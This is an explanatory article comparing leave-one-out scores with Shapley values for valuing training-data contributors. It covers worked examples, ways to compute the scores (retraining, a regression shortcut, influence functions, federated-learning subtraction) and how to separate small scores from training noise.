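# Leave-one-out scores for data contributors, compared with the Shapley value

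## What leave-one-out and the Shapley value measure

Many machine-learning models learn from data that several parties supply. Hospitals may pool patient records to train a diagnostic model, or a company may license the works of many artists to train an image generator. The finished model does not show how much each party's data contributed to its performance. Data valuation is the field of machine learning that assigns each party a number for this contribution, which the parties may use to divide a payment, decide whose licence to renew, or find out whose data do harm. The leave-one-out score (LOO) and the Shapley value are two of its basic methods. Both compare models trained with and without a party's data, but they can give the same party very different numbers.

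*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) works through one such case, in which copyright owners share the revenue from a generative model trained on their works. Platforms that host independent creators can often share revenue pro rata. Wang and colleagues argue that this does not carry over to generative models, because training on many sources at once is a black box, and nobody can tell from a new picture whose works it draws on.

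### Contributors, coalitions and utility

A contributor is a person or organisation whose data receive a single score. In *What is your data worth*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) allow those data to be anything from one training example to a whole collection. In one experiment, they score 22 UK health centres whose patient records together train a model to predict cancer diagnoses.

A coalition is any subset of the contributors, including the empty set and the full coalition N of all n contributors. The term comes from game theory, where the contributors would be called players.

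The utility of a coalition S, written v(S), is the measured performance of a model trained on the data of the contributors in S, minus a stated baseline. Performance is often the share of a held-out test set that the model classifies correctly. Wang and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that a model would generate the particular picture or text a customer is paying for. Their baseline is a model trained only on public-domain material. In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2022) use as their baseline the best predictor that gives every case the same answer. Subtracting a baseline lowers every utility by the same amount, so it doesn't affect either score, because both use only differences between utilities.

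Contributor i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is v(S with i) minus v(S), the change in utility when i joins. It can be large for one coalition and zero for another, and it is negative when i's data make the model worse.

### The two formulas

The leave-one-out score is a contributor's marginal contribution to all the others together:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(i) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

A developer computes contributor i's leave-one-out score by training one model on all the data and another on all the data except i's, then subtracting the second model's performance from the first's. If retraining would take too much compute, the developer can use an approximation that needs less.

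The Shapley value takes in i's marginal contributions to every coalition and averages them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley, whose name it bears, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) he gave a recipe that is easy to follow by hand. Put the contributors in a random order, with every order equally likely, and let them join one at a time. Each changes the utility of the group already assembled, and the expected size of that change is the contributor's value. As a sum over coalitions, this becomes

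$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{\Delta_i(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where S runs over all coalitions that do not contain i, Δᵢ(S) is i's marginal contribution to S, |S| is the number of contributors in S, and the binomial coefficient counts how many such coalitions have that size.

The weights come from counting the orders in which contributors can join. Contributor i joins coalition S when the members of S come before i and everyone else comes after. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 contributors in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Since there are n! orders in all, the weight on S is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. Writing out the binomial coefficient turns the binomial form into this factorial form. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) gives the factorial form for federated learning, in which contributors keep their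 data and send only model updates to a server. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) gives both the average over orders and the binomial form.

### A worked example with three contributors

Suppose contributors A and B hold identical data, as two resellers of the same archive would, and C holds different data. Utility is the gain in test accuracy over the baseline, in percentage points. The three contributors can form eight coalitions, including the empty one.

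| Coalition | Utility | Enters a leave-one-out score? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no |
| A | 12 | no |
| B | 12 | no |
| C | 9 | no |
| A, B | 12 | yes |
| A, C | 18 | yes |
| B, C | 18 | yes |
| A, B, C | 18 | yes |

Adding B's copy to A's data changes nothing in this simplified example, but in real training a second copy doubles the weight of the copied examples and may shift the model a little.

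Each leave-one-out score is the utility of the full set, v(ABC) = 18, minus the utility without that contributor. Without A the utility is v(BC) = 18, so A scores 18 − 18 = 0. B scores 0 in the same way. Without C the utility is v(AB) = 12, so C scores 18 − 12 = 6.

A and B score zero even though the table shows that either one's data alone would bring the model to 12 of its 18 points. This happens because A and B have the same data, and the calculation for each leaves the other in place. If both left, utility would fall from 18 to 9, a loss that appears in neither score. The three scores add up to 6, and the other 12 points, exactly what A and B's data achieve without C, are credited to no one.

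Zhang and colleagues show the same effect on a small two-dimensional dataset, scoring individual training points for a classifier that takes a vote among the five nearest points. For the test points they chose, only three training points had nonzero leave-one-out values. After they duplicated the whole dataset, every leave-one-out value was zero, while most of the nonzero Shapley values stayed nonzero. The mechanism does not depend on the dataset being small. Wang and colleagues say leave-one-out does worst when data is duplicated across copyright owners, which they regard as common in machine learning.

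For the Shapley value, the three contributors can join in six orders. Each row below shows what each of them adds on arrival.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| **Average** | **5.5** | **5.5** | **7** |

Every row adds up to 18 because the utility rises from 0 to 18 as the contributors join, so the averages also add up to 18. A and B receive 11 points between them because whichever joins first gets the credit for the data they share, and each joins first in half of the orders.

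The coalition formula gives the same result. The coalitions without A are the empty one, B alone, C alone, and B and C together, and their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. A's marginal contributions to them are 12, 0, 9 and 0, so A's value is 12/3 + 9/6 = 5.5.

The Shapley formula divides by the binomial coefficient, but the first equation in *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) multiplies by it. Anyone who implemented the equation as printed would get values of 10, 10 and 13 for A, B and C, a total of 33 points for a model worth 18. This is evidently a misprint, because the paper lists efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the utility of the full coalition, among the properties of the Shapley value.

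Kwon and Zou calculate the Shapley value by averaging a contributor's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the same size, then averaging the results over the sizes. A adds 12 to an empty coalition, 4.5 on average to a coalition of one, and 0 to the coalition of two, so its Shapley value is the mean, 5.5. For C the figures are 9, 6 and 6, with a mean of 7. The leave-one-out (LOO) score is the last figure in each list, and is therefore one of the n terms in the Shapley average. The two scores differ to the extent that a contributor adds more, or less, to smaller coalitions on average than to the coalition of all the others.

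### What question each score answers

LOO measures how much accuracy the model would lose if one contributor left and everyone else stayed. For some decisions, that is the right quantity. If a developer has already secured data from B and C, not renewing A's licence loses no accuracy, so A's Shapley value of 5.5 would be a poor guide to whether to renew. But LOO scores apply to only one departure at a time. Dropping both A and B would lower accuracy by 9 points, even though each has a LOO score of zero.

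The Shapley value measures what a contributor adds on average, before it is known who else is present. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) calls it an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. In the example, A adds 12 points in two joining orders, 9 in one and nothing in the other three, which averages to 5.5. Most of the situations included in this average will never arise once all three contributors have signed. Using the value to divide a payment assumes that nobody should earn more or less for happening to join first. Shapley derived the formula from axioms about fair division, and the calculation does not show whether those axioms suit a data market.

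Economists knew of this contrast long before machine learning researchers did. In Shapley's 1967 paper, some traders each hold a right glove and others a left glove. A complete pair is worth a dollar, and an unmatched glove is worth nothing. With two right gloves and one left, competitive pricing makes right gloves worthless because they are in oversupply. Leave-one-out also gives them a value of zero, since removing either one still leaves a complete pair. Shapley's value gives each holder of a right glove about 17 cents and the holder of the left glove about 67. He interpreted the 17 cents as credit for bargaining power, since the holders of right gloves could threaten to withdraw together. A and B are in much the same position, because removing either one doesn't reduce the model's utility but removing both cuts it in half.

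The same dispute arises outside economics and machine learning, over how to credit people and organisations for good works that several of them made possible. The usual measure is counterfactual impact, the value of the world with an agent minus its value without that agent, which is the leave-one-out formula. Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that this measure gives unintuitive results when several parties are involved and that the Shapley value does better. The argument is persuasive for assigning credit afterwards, but less so for someone deciding what to do next when the others' choices are already fixed, because that person needs to know how much difference their acting would make.

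LOO accounts for how a contributor's data interact with the data of all the other contributors together, but not with the data of any smaller group. For example, C's data alone are worth 9, but C's score is 6 because C's data overlap with the rest. LOO does not measure how useful A's data would be without B's. The common complaint that LOO overlooks interactions between datasets is therefore slightly overstated. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) makes this complaint about LOO, which it describes as a prevalent way to score participants in federated learning.

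Ghorbani and Zou stress that the value of data depends on the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the rest of the training data, and this is true of both scores. Patient records that are very useful for predicting whether someone will develop heart disease may be less useful for predicting the age at which it starts. Among the 22 health centres they studied, the one in Nottingham received a clearly negative Shapley value for predicting colon cancer. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that its patients differed from the general population, which could explain the negative value even if the records were accurate. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly in age.

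Both scores depend on the other contributors, so neither gives a contributor a stable price for a dataset. In the example, when A and C are the only contributors, A has a leave-one-out score of 18 − 9 = 9 and a Shapley value of 10.5, the average of 12 and 9. When B joins with a copy of A's data, A's leave-one-out score drops to 0 and its Shapley value to 5.5, although A's data have not changed.

### How many trainings each score needs

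Computing LOO for all n contributors takes n + 1 trainings, one on the full data and one with each contributor left out. The exact Shapley value requires the utility of every coalition, which takes up to 2ⁿ trainings (one fewer if the baseline needs no training). For A, B and C, LOO takes four trainings and the Shapley value up to eight. With ten contributors the counts are 11 and up to 1,024, and with the 22 health centres they are 23 and up to 4,194,304.

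Exact Shapley values are therefore practical only for a handful of contributors. Wang and colleagues expect their royalty scheme to work best with such small groups, and in one experiment the copyright owners are four painters, who form only 16 coalitions. For larger groups, developers estimate the value from a sample of joining orders. Ghorbani and Zou do this, and they also stop working through an order once more data barely changes the model's performance.

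LOO takes less computation than the Shapley value, which explains much of its appeal and has encouraged researchers to use it as a substitute. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues call it a crude approximation of the Shapley value. That description is fair when the aim is to reproduce Shapley values. It fits less well when a developer wants to know the effect of one contributor leaving, because LOO measures that effect directly and the Shapley value would only approximate it.

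### Where the two scores come from

Leave-one-out comes from regression diagnostics, which check whether a few unusual observations are distorting a fitted line. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed measuring an observation's influence by deleting it, refitting the regression and recording how far the estimated coefficients moved. He expressed this distance in terms of confidence regions so that an analyst could tell a large move from a trivial one.

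One of Cook's examples was a regression of American employment on six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. Deleting 1951 moved the estimates furthest, to the edge of a 35% confidence region, even though 1956 had the largest residual after each residual was scaled by its standard error. Cook remarked that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. He also showed that a single fit is enough to apply the method in linear regression, although it appears to need n + 1 regressions, the same number as LOO today.

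Cook's distance measures how a deletion changes a model's coefficients, and LOO measures how it changes the model's performance. Kwon and Zou treat both as marginal contributions to the full dataset. They place influence functions, which estimate the effect of a deletion without retraining, in the same family.

Shapley originally proposed his value in *A value for n-person games* (1953) to measure what taking part in a game is worth to a player. Game theory assumed that players could put a value on every prospect before them, which should include the prospect of having to play a game. He showed that only one value satisfies three simple axioms. Over the following decades, economists and political scientists applied it to markets, voting power and other subjects.

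In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou brought the Shapley value to training data, as did Jia and colleagues separately. Both groups treated the sources of a training set as players and the model's performance as the players' joint winnings. Ghorbani and Zou called the result "data Shapley" and compared it with the existing leave-one-out method.

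## How to compute a leave-one-out score

Before choosing a method to calculate v(N) − v(N without i), a developer has to decide which data belong to contributor i, how to measure performance and on which test cases, and whether to adjust the training settings after removing the data. The formula does not specify these choices, and each can change the score.

### Which data to remove

A developer can score single records, all the records about one person, or everything an organisation supplied. A contributor's score does not generally equal the sum of its records' scores. *DU-Shapley* (Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about Shapley values with a toy utility that equals 1 if the training data include both of two records, x₁ and x₂, and 0 otherwise. The same utility shows the problem for LOO. Suppose one contributor supplies x₁ and another supplies two copies of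 x₂. Deleting one copy changes nothing, so each copy scores 0, but deleting both lowers the utility from 1 to 0, so the second contributor scores 1. The sum can also be too high. If a single contributor supplied one copy of each record, each record would score 1, for a total of 2, but the contributor would score only 1.

Grouping organisations has a similar effect. A and B each score 0 in the example with C, but a company that owned both would score 9 as a single contributor. With personal data, removing a hospital to score it leaves in place any records about its patients that other hospitals supplied. Scoring a patient instead requires searching every hospital's data for that patient's records and removing them.

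The unit of data left out should match the decision. A licence usually covers a whole archive, so a developer deciding whether to renew it should leave out the whole archive. Much research on training-data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training data, scores single examples instead. *GUDA* (2026), which covers image generators, is closer to scoring contributors because it defines a group's influence as the difference between the full model and a model trained without that group.

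### Which utility to use

Accuracy changes only when a prediction switches between right and wrong. Loss, a penalty based on the probability the model gave the right answer, also changes with the model's confidence. Suppose removing a contributor lowers the probability of the right answer on a test case from 0.9 to 0.6. Accuracy stays the same, but the usual logarithmic loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. A contributor can therefore score zero on accuracy but well above zero on loss. When the utility is a loss, it needs a minus sign so that a positive score still means useful data.

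Measuring value in money can change the scores even more. Suppose a customer will pay $100,000 for a model that gains at least 15 points over the baseline and nothing for a weaker one. If either A or B is removed, the model still gains 18 points, but without C it gains only 12, so C scores $100,000 and A and B score zero. If the customer required only 10 points, the developer would still be paid after losing any one contributor, so all three would score zero.

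*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and Heymann, 2025) offers a way to check how much a set of scores would change under a different utility. Semivalues are scores that average a contributor's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on coalition size. LOO is the semivalue that puts all the weight on the coalition of all the other contributors. The check is most useful when several utilities are equally defensible, or when the utility is a compromise between several criteria. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) treats the freedom to choose a utility as a fairness problem and measures how much each choice favours a given group of data points.

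### Which test set, and who controls it

Suppose half of the test cases come from cities and half from rural areas, and C's data help only with the rural ones. Without C, the model gains 20 points on city cases and 4 on rural cases, an average of 12. Adding C raises the rural gain to 16 and the average to 18, so C scores 6. C would score 1.2 on a test set with nine city cases for every rural one, and 10.8 with the proportions reversed. All three scores are valid, so whoever chooses the mix of test cases largely determines C's score.

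A company that buys a model for its own customers has good reason to test it on cases like theirs, but a consortium of hospitals has no obvious choice of test set, since each hospital would score highest on one that resembled its own patients. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume a shared external test set that represents the overall population, and in their experiments it contains equal numbers of cases from each class. They suggest that clients could generate synthetic test cases for the server to combine, although this would give the clients some control over the test used to score them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* that privacy and regulation may rule out a validation set altogether in many federated applications.

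### Whether to retune after the removal

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. The best settings for the full data may not be the best after a contributor's data is removed. Retuning usually improves the model trained on the remaining data, which lowers the removed contributor's score. If retuning raised v(AB) from 12 to 13, C's score would fall from 6 to 5. The score of 6 isolates the effect of the data, but 5 is closer to what the developer would lose, because a developer who lost C's data could also retune.

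The developer should treat the full model and the smaller ones alike. Suppose the developer searched for new settings for the model trained without A, which raised v(BC) to 18.5, but did not repeat the search for the full model, so v(ABC) stayed at 18. A would then score −0.5, even though its data is identical to B's.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, hold the settings fixed and treat them as part of the learning algorithm. Fixed settings can still mean either a fixed number of passes over the data or a fixed number of training steps. With a fixed number of passes, removing a quarter of the records also removes a quarter of the steps. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, note that their measurements of removal include this effect. Keeping the number of steps constant avoids it, but the model then sees each remaining record more often.

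### Method 1: retrain without the contributor

Retraining the model without the contributor's records follows the definition directly, but the developer also has to repeat any preparation that relied on those records, such as calculating the averages used to rescale the inputs. The second training must then begin from the original starting point, not from the finished model, which has already learned from the deleted records.

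Training is usually random, so a careful developer repeats it both with and without the contributor's data and averages the difference in results. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) treats this average as the true effect of removing the data.

Retraining can show that a reasonable guess about which data matter is wrong. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports an experiment on 50 facts that a language model had learned. Removing every training document annotated as linked to those facts lowered the retrained model's accuracy on them by only 9 percentage points. Most of the documents that mattered had no such annotation.

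Some models are designed so that a developer can remove a source without retraining. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) sets out conditions under which recombining the remaining components of a composed image generator removes a source exactly. The part that selects among the components must not have learned from all the sources, or it will keep some of the removed source's influence. The score is exact for a model built this way, but not for a conventional model trained on the same data. Another option is unlearning, which modifies the finished model to approximate one that never had the data. *GUDA* uses unlearning to avoid retraining for each group.

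Nearest-neighbour classifiers need no retraining either. They label a case by a vote among the K most similar training records, and when one of those records is removed, the next most similar takes its place. *Scalability vs. Utility* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the score, with utility defined as the share of votes for the right label. A voting record scores 1/K if its label is right and its replacement's is wrong, −1/K if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. Records outside the K nearest always score 0. To score a contributor with many records, the developer deletes them all and counts the votes again.

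### Method 2: the exact shortcut for linear regression

Linear regression also lets the developer compute the exact effect of removing a record after a single fit. Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per record, and let e be a record's residual, its actual outcome minus its fitted one. The matrix H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ turns the actual outcomes into the fitted ones. The record's diagonal entry in H, written h, is its leverage, which measures how strongly the record's own outcome affects its fitted value. If the developer deleted the record and refitted the model, the record's residual would become e/(1 − h).

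A contributor usually has a block G of several records. The shortcut then uses the part of H that relates those records to one another, H_GG:

$$r_G = (I - H_{GG})^{-1} e_G$$

Here e_G contains the block's ordinary residuals, r_G contains its residuals when the model is refitted without the block, and I is the identity matrix. The formula holds if the remaining records determine the coefficients.

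These residuals show how well the other contributors' data predict the deleted records. A LOO score requires predictions for the test set, and so the new coefficients:

$$\hat\beta_{-G} = \hat\beta - (X^\top X)^{-1} X_G^\top r_G$$

In a small example, the model is a line through the origin, so its only coefficient is the slope. Contributors A and B again hold identical data, one record each, and C holds two records.

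| Record | x | y | Fitted value | Residual e | Leverage h | e/(1 − h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.1 | −1.11 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.1 | −1.11 |
| C, first | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C, second | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.67 |

The sum of xy is 20 and the sum of x² is 10, so the slope is 2. The last column gives the residual when only that record is gone. For C as a whole, every entry of H_GG is 0.4, and the calculation is

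$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new slope is 2 − (2 × 2 + 2 × 3)/10 = 1. Refitting without C's records gives the same slope, because A's and B's records lie on a line with slope 1. That line misses C's records by 2 and 3. C's first record looked unimportant on its own because the full model fitted it perfectly, but its residual is 2 once both of C's records are removed.

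Let the utility be minus the squared error on one test case with x = 1 and y = 2. The full model predicts this case perfectly, and removing C raises the squared error to 1, so C scores 1. Without A, the slope is 19/9, or about 2.11, so A and B each score 0.01. Their scores are not exactly zero because least squares gives a repeated record double weight. If the test case had y = 1 instead, C would score −1, and A and B would each score 0.23.

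### Method 3: estimate the effect with influence functions

Most models have no exact shortcut. Influence functions estimate the effect of a removal from a single trained model by asking what would happen if the contributor's records counted very slightly less, then extrapolating to their full removal. With minus the test loss as the utility, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{LOO}(G) \approx \nabla L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)^\top \, Q^{-1} \sum_{z \in G} \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

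where θ̂ stands for the trained model's parameters, L_test is the test loss and ℓ(z, θ̂) is the loss on training record z. The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, the direction and rate at which a loss changes with the parameters. Q is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and describes its curvature.

To apply the formula, a developer adds up the gradients of the contributor's records and multiplies the sum by the inverse Hessian to estimate how far the parameters would move without those records. Multiplying the result by the test gradient gives the estimated change in test loss. The estimate for a group of records is the sum of the estimates for each record, so scoring another contributor takes little extra work. Some software reports the effect of adding weight to a record instead of removing it, which reverses the sign.

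The derivation assumes that the training loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), that training has reached its minimum, and that the removal is small enough for a straight-line extrapolation. The regression example meets the first two conditions but not the third. For C, the formula predicts that the slope will fall from 2 to 1.8, but it falls to 1. The prediction is wrong because the formula divides by the curvature of all the data, which is 10, while only 2 remains without C. For A, which accounts for a tenth of the curvature, the formula predicts a slope of 2.10, close to the true value of 2.11.

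In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested the estimate on larger groups. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, one at a time, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the records. The estimates ranked the groups well (their rank correlations with the true effects were 0.89 to 0.99), but they usually understated the size of the effect, sometimes by a lot. Good rankings are enough for choosing which contributor to drop, but not for dividing a payment in proportion to the scores. Koh and colleagues also show that the agreement in ranking is not guaranteed.

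Their analysis explains the connection with regression through a Newton step, which is like the influence estimate but uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. The step is exact when the loss is quadratic, as in linear regression, and yields the block formula above. However, it requires a separate matrix inverse for each group. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, offer a correction to the influence estimate that adds little computation. They find that ordinary influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing data when a model has at least about as many parameters as training records, even in logistic regression.

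Deep neural networks also break the other assumptions. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that their loss often has directions with zero or negative curvature, and that developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling. If the curvature is zero in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse, and if it is negative, the model is not at a minimum. Developers therefore replace the Hessian with an approximation that avoids these curvature problems, but the result may no longer estimate the effect of retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that influence functions in language models approximate the "proximal Bregman response", which is roughly how the finished model would change if it had to stay close to its current parameters and predictions.

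The Hessian's size is another obstacle. Li and colleagues calculate that the Hessian for one layer of GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, would take more than 80 gigabytes even with the gradients compressed to a sixteenth of their length. Their method, LoRIF, reduces the storage with further approximations.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

Li and colleagues compared LoRIF's estimates with the results of leave-one-out retraining. They fine-tuned GPT2-small on 1,024 text sequences, then retrained it 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. They did these 51 runs with each of 50 random seeds, for 2,550 runs in all. For each of 487 test passages, they ranked the 50 removals by estimated effect and by average true effect. The mean correlation between the two rankings was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method. Estimates this weak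 contain some information about single examples but are not accurate enough to base individual payments on.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, does much better on a different test. It computes the influence function exactly by working backwards through every step of training, without assuming that training reached a minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the data and compared predicted with actual losses. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, because even an exact influence function is a straight-line extrapolation.

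These figures are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues'. MAGIC predicts how one training run would have changed, with its random elements held fixed, while the GPT2-small experiment averaged over runs. Also, a random 1% of the data is unlike a contributor's records, which may resemble one another and be the only ones of their kind. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) explains why adding up individual scores can fail for such groups. Utilities that assign very different values to combinations of data can produce the same individual scores, and therefore the same sum.

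*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tested groups of sentences directly by training 270 small language models with different groups removed. It cautions that influence scores may not predict the size of the effect and may miss redundancy within a group, where a model changes noticeably only after all of the group's sentences are removed.

The choice between retraining and estimation depends largely on the number of contributors. With three contributors, retraining takes only four runs and gives the actual effect, while influence functions are at their least reliable because each contributor may hold a large share of the data. With thousands of small contributors, retraining for each is usually impractical, and estimates require less extrapolation because each removal changes the data less. MAGIC takes as much compute as three to five trainings for each quantity it predicts, but if that quantity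 is the average loss on the whole test set, one calculation covers every contributor. A developer could also estimate all the scores and retrain only for the contributors whose payment or licence depends on the result.

### Method 4: subtract a client's update in federated learning

In federated learning, the server sends the current model M₀ to the clients, each client trains it on its own data, and the server combines their changes into a new model M. With simple averaging over n clients, client i's update Uᵢ is its change divided by n, and M is M₀ plus all the updates. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues define the client's score for the round as

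$$\mathrm{LOO}(i) = v(M) - v(M - U_i)$$

Computing the score this way takes one subtraction and one extra evaluation, with no further training. Secure aggregation is a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Under it, only the client can do the subtraction, so clients report their own scores.

Subtracting a client's weighted update from the combined model does not give the model that the other clients would have produced, partly because the remaining updates keep their old weights. Suppose three clients hold identical data and each moves a parameter from 0 to 3, its best value. The average is 3, and subtracting one client's weighted update of 1 leaves 2. Every client therefore gets a positive score, although any two of them would have reached 3 without the third. A server with access to the individual updates can avoid this problem by recomputing the average without that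 client.

A more basic difference remains even after reweighting, because subtraction holds the other clients' updates fixed. If the client had never taken part, the others would have started the second round from a different model and computed different updates, perhaps making up for some of the missing data. Subtraction also leaves M₀ unchanged, including everything the client contributed in earlier rounds. A client whose data greatly improved the model in round 1 may therefore score close to zero in round 10, even if the federation would have ended with a much worse model without it.

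Results from centralised training also suggest that timing matters. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) scored training data step by step while training a GPT2 model. General text contributed a relatively large amount early on, and text related to the final task dominated later. A score from one late round would miss the early contribution. Adding up the scores from all rounds would include it, but would not show how the other clients would have responded to a client's absence.

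Subtracting a client's update is a reasonable way to check whether it helped or harmed the model in a particular round. But to measure the value of the client's participation in the federation, the server has to rerun the whole process without that client.

### What software means by "LOO"

Some programs use the name "leave-one-out" for a different calculation. In the *DU-Shapley* experiments, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues replaced the full coalition with one smaller dataset, sampled from the other contributors' data, and measured how much contributor i added to it, because contributions to large datasets tend to be small. In the example with A, B and C, sampling whole contributors this way could give A a score of 12 (when the sample is empty), 9 (when it contains only C) or 0 (when it contains B). A's standard LOO score is always 0. The sampled version is closer to a one-draw estimate of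 a Shapley-style average, so its benchmark results are weak evidence of how well the standard score would have done.

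## How to tell a leave-one-out score from training noise

Training twice on the same data usually produces models with slightly different accuracies. This happens because most neural networks start from random parameters and train on shuffled data, and some low-level software gives slightly different results each time it runs. A LOO score is the difference between two accuracies that both vary in this way, and a contributor's true effect may be smaller than the variation.

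In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured how much accuracy varied between training runs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an image classifier 100 times with every source of randomness switched on, then 100 times with each of several sources acting alone. Accuracy was about 90%, and its standard deviation was between 0.21 and 0.26 percentage points in every case, so fixing only some of the sources hardly reduced the variation.

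Training noise is a bigger problem for the difference between two accuracies than for either accuracy alone. If a model is 90% accurate with a contributor's data and 89.95% accurate without it, the leave-one-out score is only 0.05 points, but it contains the random errors of both training runs. If those errors are independent, the score has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run's accuracy.

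### How many runs a small score needs

Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation σ of 0.3 points, and a contributor's true score is 0.05. The developer trains m models with the contributor and m without, then subtracts one average from the other. To bring the standard error (the typical size of the error in the result) down to 0.025, half the true score, the developer needs

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}, \qquad m = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\mathrm{SE}^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.3^2}{0.025^2} = 288$$

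With 288 trainings that include the contributor and 288 that don't, the true score is two standard errors from zero, so the measured score would differ significantly from zero (at the usual 5% level) only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 565 trainings of each kind.

The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the true score, so a score of 0.5 needs only three runs of each kind for the same relative precision. In the example with A, B and C, a single pair of runs would make C's score of 6 obvious, since the noise in one difference is about 0.42 points. The true scores of A and B are both 0, but a single pair of runs could easily give either of them anything from −0.8 to 0.8. One would probably score higher than the other even though their data are identical. More runs would never prove that A's score is exactly zero, but 70 of each kind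 would narrow the margin of error to about 0.1.

### Larger test sets and shared seeds

A developer can also reduce σ itself, for example by training for longer. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.56 points after 4 passes over the data and 0.15 after 64. With the longer training, models that did unusually well on one half of the test images did almost no better than average on the other half. Most of the remaining variation therefore came from the limited size of the 10,000-image test set. Jordan estimated that the variance in accuracy on the underlying population was about a twentieth as large, equivalent to a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points.

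A larger test set is therefore an attractive alternative to more training. With σ at 0.15, the calculation above gives 72 runs of each kind instead of 288, and with σ near 0.03 it gives three or four. However, Jordan found that models differed more in real quality after short training, in some unstable fine-tuning, and when the test and training data came from different distributions. The last exception could matter when contributors draw their data from different populations.

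Another option is to use the same random seed for the model with the contributor and the model without. If the two accuracies then have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{m}}$$

With ρ = 0.9, the 288 pairs of runs fall to 29. With ρ = 0, sharing seeds achieves nothing.

For deep networks trained from scratch, ρ may be close to zero. Summers and Dinneen repeated a training run with every random choice fixed, but changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes over the data, the two models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points. The gap narrowed to 0.12 points by the end, but over many such runs the tiny change produced about as much variation as a new seed. Removing a contributor's data is a far larger change. Linear models stayed on nearly the same training path after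 the one-weight change.

Shared seeds look more promising when the developer fine-tunes an existing model. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, altered the copy slightly, and trained both with the same randomness. Changing a single weight early in training reliably made the two networks diverge, but the same change later did not. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. Kwok and colleagues mainly compared the networks' parameters and internal workings, so their results do not give a value for ρ. A developer can estimate ρ from a few pairs of runs.

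It is better to share a seed within each pair of runs and change it between pairs than to use one seed for everything. With a single seed, the result would be precise but would describe the contributor's effect for that seed only.

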